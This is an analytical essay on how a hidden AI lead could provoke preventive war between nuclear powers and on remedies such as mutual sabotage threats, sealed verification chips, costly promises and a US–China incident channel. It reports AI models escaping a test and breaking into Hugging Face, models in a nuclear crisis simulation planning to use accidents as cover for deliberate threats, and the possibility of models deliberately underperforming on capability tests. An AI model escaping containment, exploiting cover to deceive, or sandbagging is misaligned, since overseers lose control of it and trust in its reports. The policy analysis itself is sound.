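Say two states dispute something worth 1. The rival expects to get 0.5 under the present balance and 0.1 if the other side gains a decisive lead. Fighting now is worth 0.4 to it, after the costs of an ordinary war. The present counts for a quarter of the total and the future for three quarters. If the rival gives probability *q* to a hidden lead, waiting is worth

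0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × [(1 − *q*) × 0.5 + *q* × 0.1] = 0.5 − 0.3*q*.

This is less than 0.4 when *q* exceeds one third. A rival that puts *q* at 40 per cent therefore attacks even if the hidden model is no better than the public ones, because the calculation depends only on what the rival believes.

The other side could try to keep the peace by making concessions. If it gives up the whole disputed value for now, waiting is worth 0.625 − 0.3*q* to the rival, which waits unless *q* exceeds 75 per cent. If the rival is certain of the lead, however, waiting is worth only 0.325 even with that concession. The leader would have to promise not to use its future strength, and the rival may have no reason to trust that promise.

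Nuclear weapons change the result. Suppose a nuclear war would lower the rival's payoff by a further 5, five times the disputed value. An attack that causes one is then worth −4.6, while waiting is worth at least 0.2 even if the lead is certain. If an ordinary attack instead has probability *e* of becoming nuclear, it is worth 0.4 − 5*e*, which falls to 0.2 when *e* is 4 per cent. At that risk or above, the rival has no reason to attack, however sure it is of the lead.

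That conclusion fails if the lead threatens the retaliatory force, because the rival could then lose its independence as well as the dispute. If the rival values that outcome at −10 instead of 0.1, waiting is worth 0.5 − 7.875*q*. The table shows how large *q* must be before the rival attacks.

| What the rival fears | No risk of nuclear war | 4% risk | Nuclear war certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing most of the dispute | Above 33% | Never attacks | Never attacks |
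| Losing its retaliatory force and independence | Above 1.3% | Above 3.8% | Above 65% |

All these values are invented, and leaders don't calculate so neatly, but the example shows why the argument about submarines and launchers matters to a rival's decision. A state that trusts its second-strike force can tolerate a rival's economic or conventional lead. If it loses that trust, even a small suspicion could make a limited attack look attractive, provided it thinks the attack probably won't become nuclear.

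Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt whether a decisive lead is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use the lead to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival gives each of these a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, *q* is 12.5 per cent. That is too low for an attack in the first row of the table. In the second row it is high enough for a limited attack with a 4 per cent nuclear risk, but too low for an attack that makes nuclear war certain.

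### How secrecy calms or alarms a rival

A state that doesn't know its rival has an AI lead has no reason to attack over it. The leading state also has little chance to intimidate anyone while its lead stays secret. If it announces that it can find the rival's launchers, the rival can move them, add decoys and look for the source of the information.

Secrecy can also make an attack less likely to succeed, because the rival may not know where the model is. The developer can also keep copies of the weights at several sites. The example assumed that an attack would end the lead. If the attack instead has an even chance of success and leaves the rival with 0.1 if it fails, attacking is worth 0.25 instead of 0.4, and without nuclear risk the threshold in the first row rises from 33 to 83 per cent. A frightened rival could respond by choosing a larger target, such as a region's electricity supply,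 which would make escalation more likely.

The danger is that secrecy also prevents reassurance. Suppose a rival starts with a 10 per cent suspicion of a hidden lead, and a leading company then stops publishing results. If companies with such a lead go quiet 80 per cent of the time and others 40 per cent, the suspicion rises to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 18%.

If companies without a lead go quiet only 10 per cent of the time, the probability that a quiet company has a lead rises to 47 per cent. Sudden silence from a company that usually publishes a lot is therefore more alarming than silence from one that never does.

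A rival may also misjudge what a company's model means for the company's government. Patell and Guest cite a study of Chinese military researchers' reactions to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The Chinese researchers repeatedly treated the company's ability as part of American state power. Although the Pentagon was in court with Anthropic in 2026, a foreign planner might still assume the government could use whatever the company had. The NSA's reported use of Mythos during the dispute gives that assumption some support.

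### An intrusion that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into the company Hugging Face. The main model was unreleased. No public account suggests that the models came close to accessing a nuclear system.

If the same thing happened to a defence ministry, its security staff would see stolen credentials and a flaw that nobody had reported, which are also signs of a foreign intelligence service. Even if the ministry traced the intrusion to an American AI company, it would have to decide whether the company was truthfully reporting an accident or an intelligence agency was using the test as cover. The decision would be most dangerous if the network carried early-warning data or launch orders, since an accidental intrusion there could look like the start of a disarming strike.

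Because the model is unreleased, the ministry cannot recreate the test to see whether the model behaves the same way, as it could with a public model. The developer could show its records, but they might reveal how the model works or how good it is at hacking. Keeping the model secret to protect the lead would therefore also make an honest explanation harder to believe.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated nuclear crises between language models and included accidents, in which the program replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that model. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and some models tried to take advantage of them. Claude reasoned that its accident might "provide cover" for deliberate nuclear threats, while Gemini aimed to exploit its new reputation for recklessness. Governments may behave better than these models, but the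 example shows why an opponent might distrust a true claim that an action was an accident.

### Advice from a model in a crisis

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that these states have not agreed on what human control requires or how to enforce it. A human could still make the final decision after reading a model's summary of the crisis and its list of options.

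Payne's experiment tested how models would act as leaders. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played fictional nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. They then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

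| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use or worse | Games with a strategic nuclear threat or worse | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Gemini chose all-out war once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only 25 per cent of the time.

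GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four against the other models. With a deadline, it became much more aggressive and won six of eight. If its six wins had fallen at random among the twelve games, the chance that all six would be in games with a deadline would have been only 3 per cent. But Payne used different scenarios for the two groups, which may also have affected its behaviour.

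A much larger experiment found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend an action in 151 scenarios written by specialists. The researchers made 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences that raised the stakes, and gave each prompt to every model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. The models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

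The two results are easier to reconcile than they look. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each time. If every choice independently had a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

of the games would include at least one use. The rest of the difference may come from the setting. Payne's models had to defeat an opponent who was also escalating, and some briefings told them that the opportunity might not come again. Jensen and colleagues asked for one decision at a time, with nobody to beat.

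The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts, and in 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Two officials who ask the same question might therefore get different advice, one to make a nuclear threat and the other to respond conventionally. Models chose nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 per cent when they advised the United States. This difference is not necessarily bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and the experiment had no human answers for comparison.

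Both experiments used public models. Jensen and colleagues warn that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently and needs separate tests. A government variant may have further training and access to secret war plans, and its users may ask it to compare options rather than act as president. The language a model reasons in could also matter, since an earlier study cited by Jensen and colleagues found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

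It is hard to predict whether a government variant would be more or less aggressive than the public models. Developers may train it to refuse less, but the public models hardly ever refused these questions, so this alone would probably make little difference. Training on military doctrine could make it more cautious about nuclear threats or more willing to recommend them. Only people with access to the variant can find out, and they would have to ask each question many times.

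## Proposals to keep a hidden lead from causing a war

A state may attack because it wrongly fears that its rival has an AI lead, so a remedy has to reassure it about projects it cannot see. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. Other researchers propose chips that can prove how their owners use them, or promises that the leading state could not break without seriously harming itself. The United States and China have agreed to much more limited measures, a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

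### What a secret project leaves to see

The site of a large training run is hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, and foreign agencies can also track chip orders. But a photograph doesn't show what the computers are doing, so a company could train a secret model at the same site where it runs its public ones.

Post-training can leave far fewer traces. DeepSeek reported that post-training took only about 5,000 of the chip hours it spent on V3. The Chinese army laboratory whose sixteen chips would need 20 years for the whole run could do this part in

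5,000 / 16 ≈ 313 hours,

or 13 days. Two servers can hold sixteen such chips, and no satellite would find them. Some newer models need much longer post-training, but it can still bring large gains, as Zhipu reported for GLM-5.3.

A better algorithm may leave no physical trace. If researchers find a way to train the same model with a quarter of the computing power, their company can use 25,000 chips instead of 100,000, or keep all its chips and train a better model. An observer who only counts chips would underestimate the company's capability in both cases.

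A state would again need many chips to run thousands of copies of a secret model for AI research. It could run the copies in ordinary commercial data centres, where outsiders would have trouble telling their research from customers' requests.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who is now Meta's chief AI officer. The name is modelled on the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. They argue that if one state's project seemed about to give it dominance, its rivals would disable the project. The rivals could spy on it and secretly corrupt its training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on its power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. A state that expects this has less reason to try for dominance.

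The authors think AI projects are already vulnerable enough for such a stand-off to exist. To make it more stable, they want states to explain what would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspections.

The threat has to be much more reliable than a nuclear one. Suppose dominance is worth *G* to a state, a sabotaged project costs it *L*, and its rivals have probability *s* of finding and disabling the project in time. The attempt pays on average unless

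*s* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the gain from dominance is ten times the loss from a disabled project, *s* has to be above 91 per cent for deterrence to work. Rivals that detect nine projects in ten, and disable nine in ten of those, reach only 81 per cent. Nuclear retaliation can deter at a much lower probability because the loss is so large. If the loss is a hundred times the gain, a 1 per cent chance is enough.

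Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, doubts that rivals could observe AI progress well enough for MAIM to work. Hendrycks and his co-authors count on espionage as well as satellites. That answers the objection fairly well for a large company, where a foreign service may need only one employee or one badly protected account, but less well for a small team on a classified network, which may be post-training a model that is already publicly known.

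Critics also ask what would justify sabotage, since AI improves gradually and there may be no obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about AI systems taking over AI research and rapidly improving their successors, which would be a reasonable red line. But companies automate research gradually too, and an outsider would have to know whether people or AI systems were doing the work inside the laboratory. Supporters of MAIM reply that nuclear powers have also lived with vague red lines, and that uncertainty may make a state more careful.

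A developer can also divide training among several sites and store copies of the weights elsewhere, so losing one data centre might only delay the project. Supporters answer that the largest runs still need big sites with fast connections, and that malicious code in shared software could damage every site. A delay may also be enough for a rival only a few months behind.

The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Bombing a data centre in another nuclear power's territory is an act of war, and even a cyberattack could cut off electricity to a city. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so a state might retaliate for sabotage that never happened. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree on the steps of escalation in advance and to begin with covert or limited attacks. That could help, but victims are most likely to blame the wrong country when an attack is covert.

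Specialists disagree about how likely states are to carry out the threat. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who think preventive conflict most likely, and Burdette and colleagues among those who think it least likely. If Burdette and colleagues are right, war over AI is a smaller danger, but the threat behind MAIM is also less believable.

MAIM could deter a huge training run that rivals can see. It would do little against secret post-training or a secret algorithm, because rivals can't sabotage a project they haven't found. It may also make secrecy more common, since a developer that fears sabotage has a good reason to hide its work.

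### How a chip could prove a limit on its use

Verification could reassure a rival without an attack, but an inspector who sees enough to check a training run may also learn how to copy it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose giving the inspector's job to a device attached to the chip. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going in or out pass through this processor.
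2. During training, the guarantee processor records how many operations the AI chip performs.
3. The processors in a cluster exchange encrypted and authenticated messages and add up their records.
4. They produce a statement such as "this model used fewer than 10^26 operations" and sign it with a private key that never leaves the enclosure.
5. The rival checks the signature. It learns that the statement is true but not the exact number of operations, the training data or the model's design.

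The processors have to work together because no single chip knows how large the run is. Suppose 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they would reach 10^26 operations after

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 10^5) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. The processors could then simply report that the run had passed the limit, or refuse to continue it.

If someone opened the enclosure, it would erase the private key and could destroy the AI chip. The processor might need a software update every three months to keep the chip running, so that states could repair security flaws and change the rules.

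A fixed limit on training operations allows more capable models as algorithms improve. If better methods keep halving the necessary computing every eight months, then 16 months from now a run of 10^26 operations will achieve what takes 4 × 10^26 today. States would have to keep lowering the limit, or test what the finished model can do. Sealed chips could also prove the result of such a test, but nobody yet knows how to stop a developer from training a model to do badly on it deliberately.

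### Chips outside the system

A signed statement covers only the chips that took part. A state could secretly make chips without the enclosure, stockpile older ones or tamper with a few sealed ones. In *Part III* of the same study, Aarne and Petrie (2025) want an international body to keep a register of chip factories, important chips and data centres. Inspectors would watch production, and intelligence agencies would look for secret sites, much as they look for secret nuclear programmes.

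The inspectors would also take a random sample of finished devices apart. If they test a share *p* and someone has tampered with *n* of the devices, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Testing one device in a thousand gives a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 1 per cent chance of catching a batch of ten.

Aarne and Petrie say that a developer would need many compromised chips to break a limit on large training runs, but only a few to break a rule on post-training and perhaps one to take a powerful model out of the system. The sample is therefore best at catching training runs that exceed the limit, which other methods can also detect.

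In addition to the sample, Aarne and Petrie would give each customer a random selection of devices, so that a state that had corrupted a batch could not be sure of buying it. They accept that small amounts of unregistered computing would remain, but think the system could still govern the most powerful models. That is plausible if those models keep needing enormous clusters, but less reassuring if a team can download a strong open-weight model and secretly make it much better at one military task.

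Each state would also have to trust the device. The country that designed it could leave a backdoor, as some people suspect the National Security Agency did with two encryption standards. To guard against this, two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would stop if the processors' outputs differed. Each bloc could also make one of two enclosures, with one inside the other. This might double the extra cost from, say, 5 to 10 per cent, which seems worth paying if it prevents a war.

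### A balance of power or protection for every deterrent

States could use these chips for two different purposes, which Aarne and Petrie call balance-of-power guarantees and sovereignty guarantees.

A balance-of-power guarantee prevents any state from getting too far ahead. For example, AI chips could block very large training runs unless several governments approve them, or the leading state could give others access to its best model. The leading state gives up much of its advantage, but nobody has to predict which of a model's abilities will be dangerous.

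Under a sovereignty guarantee, a state may keep its lead in AI if it proves that it cannot use its AI to threaten another state's survival. For example, its models might be unable to plan an attack on a nuclear command network, or might reliably refuse to help with one. The leader could keep its commercial and scientific advantages, so it would have less reason to reject the deal.

Deciding what to forbid is difficult because a model that finds trucks in satellite pictures for a transport company may also find missile launchers, and a model without any obvious military skill could help invent a new sensor. Patell and Guest add that the leader might have to prove both that the original model is safe and that nobody has since retrained it to refuse fewer requests.

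A balance-of-power guarantee seems easier to check because it can rely partly on counting chips and operations. A sovereignty guarantee comes closer to what a nuclear-armed rival needs to know, but it depends on post-training, where changes are hardest to see.

### Giving a rival private use of a model

Sealed chips could also let a state use a rival's closed model without getting its weights. The developer would encrypt the weights so that only particular sealed chips could unlock them. The other state would install those chips in its own data centre, and its analysts could then send encrypted questions to the chips and receive encrypted answers.

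Under what Petrie and colleagues call "irrevocable private black box access", the developer could not read the user's questions or switch the model off, and the user could not copy the model, change it or remove its safeguards. This access would have protected foreign users from the June 2026 shutdown, but a government would have to approve it before any crisis.

Sharing a model would not make the two states equal in every respect. The rival would still need enough chips, and might worry that the model gives subtly bad advice on military questions. The developer's safeguards might also block those questions. The rival could also distil the model from its answers. Above all, the leader could share one model and keep a better one for itself, so the rival would still need a way to learn about the second model.

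### What engineers have built

Parts of the technology already exist. Cloud companies use confidential computing, in which hardware encrypts data and can confirm which software is running. When Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025, confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support work spread across several chips, but Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Amazon was working on network cards that encrypt all traffic between servers. Open-source designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan, also existed.

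Nobody had built the complete device or set up the international body to oversee its production. An enclosure that resists thieves may fail against an intelligence agency that has the chip in its own laboratory and months to work on it. In February 2026, Patell and Guest cited an estimate that the technology might take "several years" to develop. Even after that, states would still own large stocks of older chips that lack it.

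### Promises that are costly to break

A leading state could instead try to convince its rivals that it would never use AI to threaten their survival, whatever models it had. Patell and Guest call this restraint. They quote Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, who say that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them", and reply that this ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately.

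They see two reasons for a rival to doubt the leading country's promise. That country may become so strong that it no longer fears the consequences of breaking its word, and a later president may have different goals from the one who made the promise. A promise is therefore more believable if breaking it would harm the country that made it.

Not every expense helps. Suppose the leader would gain *g* by exploiting its lead, and the measure it takes costs *c*.

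| Kind of cost | Possible example | Result if it keeps the promise | Result if it breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Money spent now on reassurance | −*c* | *g* − *c* |
| Instalment cost | Yearly upkeep of a foreign inspection office | −*c* | *g* − *c* |
| Tied hands | A public pledge that puts its reputation at risk | 0 | *g* − *c* |
| Reducible cost | A deposit that it gets back if it keeps its word | 0 | *g* − *c* |

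With a sunk or instalment cost, the leader still gains *g* by breaking its promise. An aggressive leader would therefore pay the cost too, wait until it was strong enough and attack. With tied hands or a reducible cost, the leader does better by keeping the promise whenever the cost *c* is greater than *g*.

Concern for its reputation is probably not enough by itself to make the United States keep a promise to China. American voters may not punish a president for breaking one, and a state that dominates all others may not care what other states think. Patell and Guest therefore find reducible costs more promising. The United States could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its commitment.

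The strongest objection is that no deposit may be large enough. If the lead is worth 10 and the deposit 3, breaking the promise still brings a gain of 7. Rapid economic growth from AI could also make a sum that looks huge today seem trivial later, and a dominant state might take its deposit back.

Patell and Guest concede that promises would probably not be enough if a rival were certain that the United States wanted to dominate it and was about to do so. But a less certain rival needs less reassurance. In the earlier example, the rival was unsure about three things and gave each a 50 per cent chance, which put the danger at 12.5 per cent. The third was whether the leader would abuse its power. If a promise cut that chance to 15 per cent, the danger would fall to about 3.75 per cent. That is just low enough to stop even a rival that feared for its independence from making a limited attack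 with a 4 per cent nuclear risk. If the rival expects to catch up, the promise needs to hold only until it does.

Some measures are possible without new technology. Developers could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the documents that describe how their models should behave. Such a rule is easy to change, so it would be a modest signal unless officials had to go through a difficult procedure to remove it. Regular diplomatic contact could show whether a government's aims were changing, though governments can easily misstate their aims in talks.

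Patell and Guest argue that restraint, even when it requires concessions, serves the United States' own interest in avoiding a war. At times during the Cold War, the country designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning.

Unlike MAIM and verification, a promise of restraint in how a state uses AI can cover every model it owns, including post-trained models and methods that nobody else knows about. If the state makes the promise before it has a lead, the promise also reveals nothing. But a rival cannot check whether a secret programme complies with the promise, and may find out about a breach only when an attack begins.

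Patell and Guest also consider stronger guarantees that would make abuse impossible. These would require a rival to verify that the known models are harmless and that no others exist. To rule out secret data centres that could train highly capable models, the rival might have to track large amounts of computing inside the United States, which no American government would readily accept.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

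Official talks between Washington and Beijing began badly in Switzerland in 2024. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the paper that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". The two sides still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

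The United States and China agreed to a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, and a separate communication channel for AI incidents, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which nearly match, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" and Beijing writes "AI". The White House gave no starting date for the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the two sides had left open which incidents would justify using it and what they would tell each other.

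Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the dialogue for the United States, said afterwards they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

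Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held a first session of the AI talks in September, and the next was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. At the start of December, public reports did not make clear whether that session had taken place or whether the channel was working. Trump and Xi expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January, and Washington was planning a 20 per cent tariff on China, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). A trade dispute could easily interrupt the AI talks, since the same officials handle both.

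### What to report through the channel

Specialists have suggested different thresholds for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into computer systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks both leaders should quickly hear about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

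A government can tell another about an AI accident only if it knows about the accident itself. 李 and 赫德林 write in *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素* that no US federal law clearly requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September sets no reporting deadline. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is designing a reporting system, but it is not a regulator. Washington could therefore learn about an accident at a US company from Beijing, although the channel is supposed to let Washington inform Beijing.

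Triolo also warned that the channel will last only if both sides protect sensitive information. A full account of an escaped model could reveal an unknown software flaw or the weak points of the network it entered. A first message could leave out most of that and give the time, the affected systems, the addresses the model used, and whether the developer has stopped it.

The timing may matter more than the detail. Suppose a ministry that finds an intruder thinks an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. If the other government would warn it before it noticed anything in half of all accidents but in only 5 per cent of deliberate attacks, an early warning raises the probability of an accident to

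0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 91%.

An explanation given after the ministry has complained is much less convincing, because a spy agency could give the same one. These numbers are invented, but they show why companies would have to report accidents to their own government within hours.

At most, the channel would alert another government to an unreleased model after the model had caused trouble, as happened publicly when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It would not detect a secret training run, let alone secret post-training.

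Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Such tests measure what a model can do, so they could reveal gains from post-training that nobody could infer from chips or electricity use. But each government would choose which models to test and which results to share. Chan thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.
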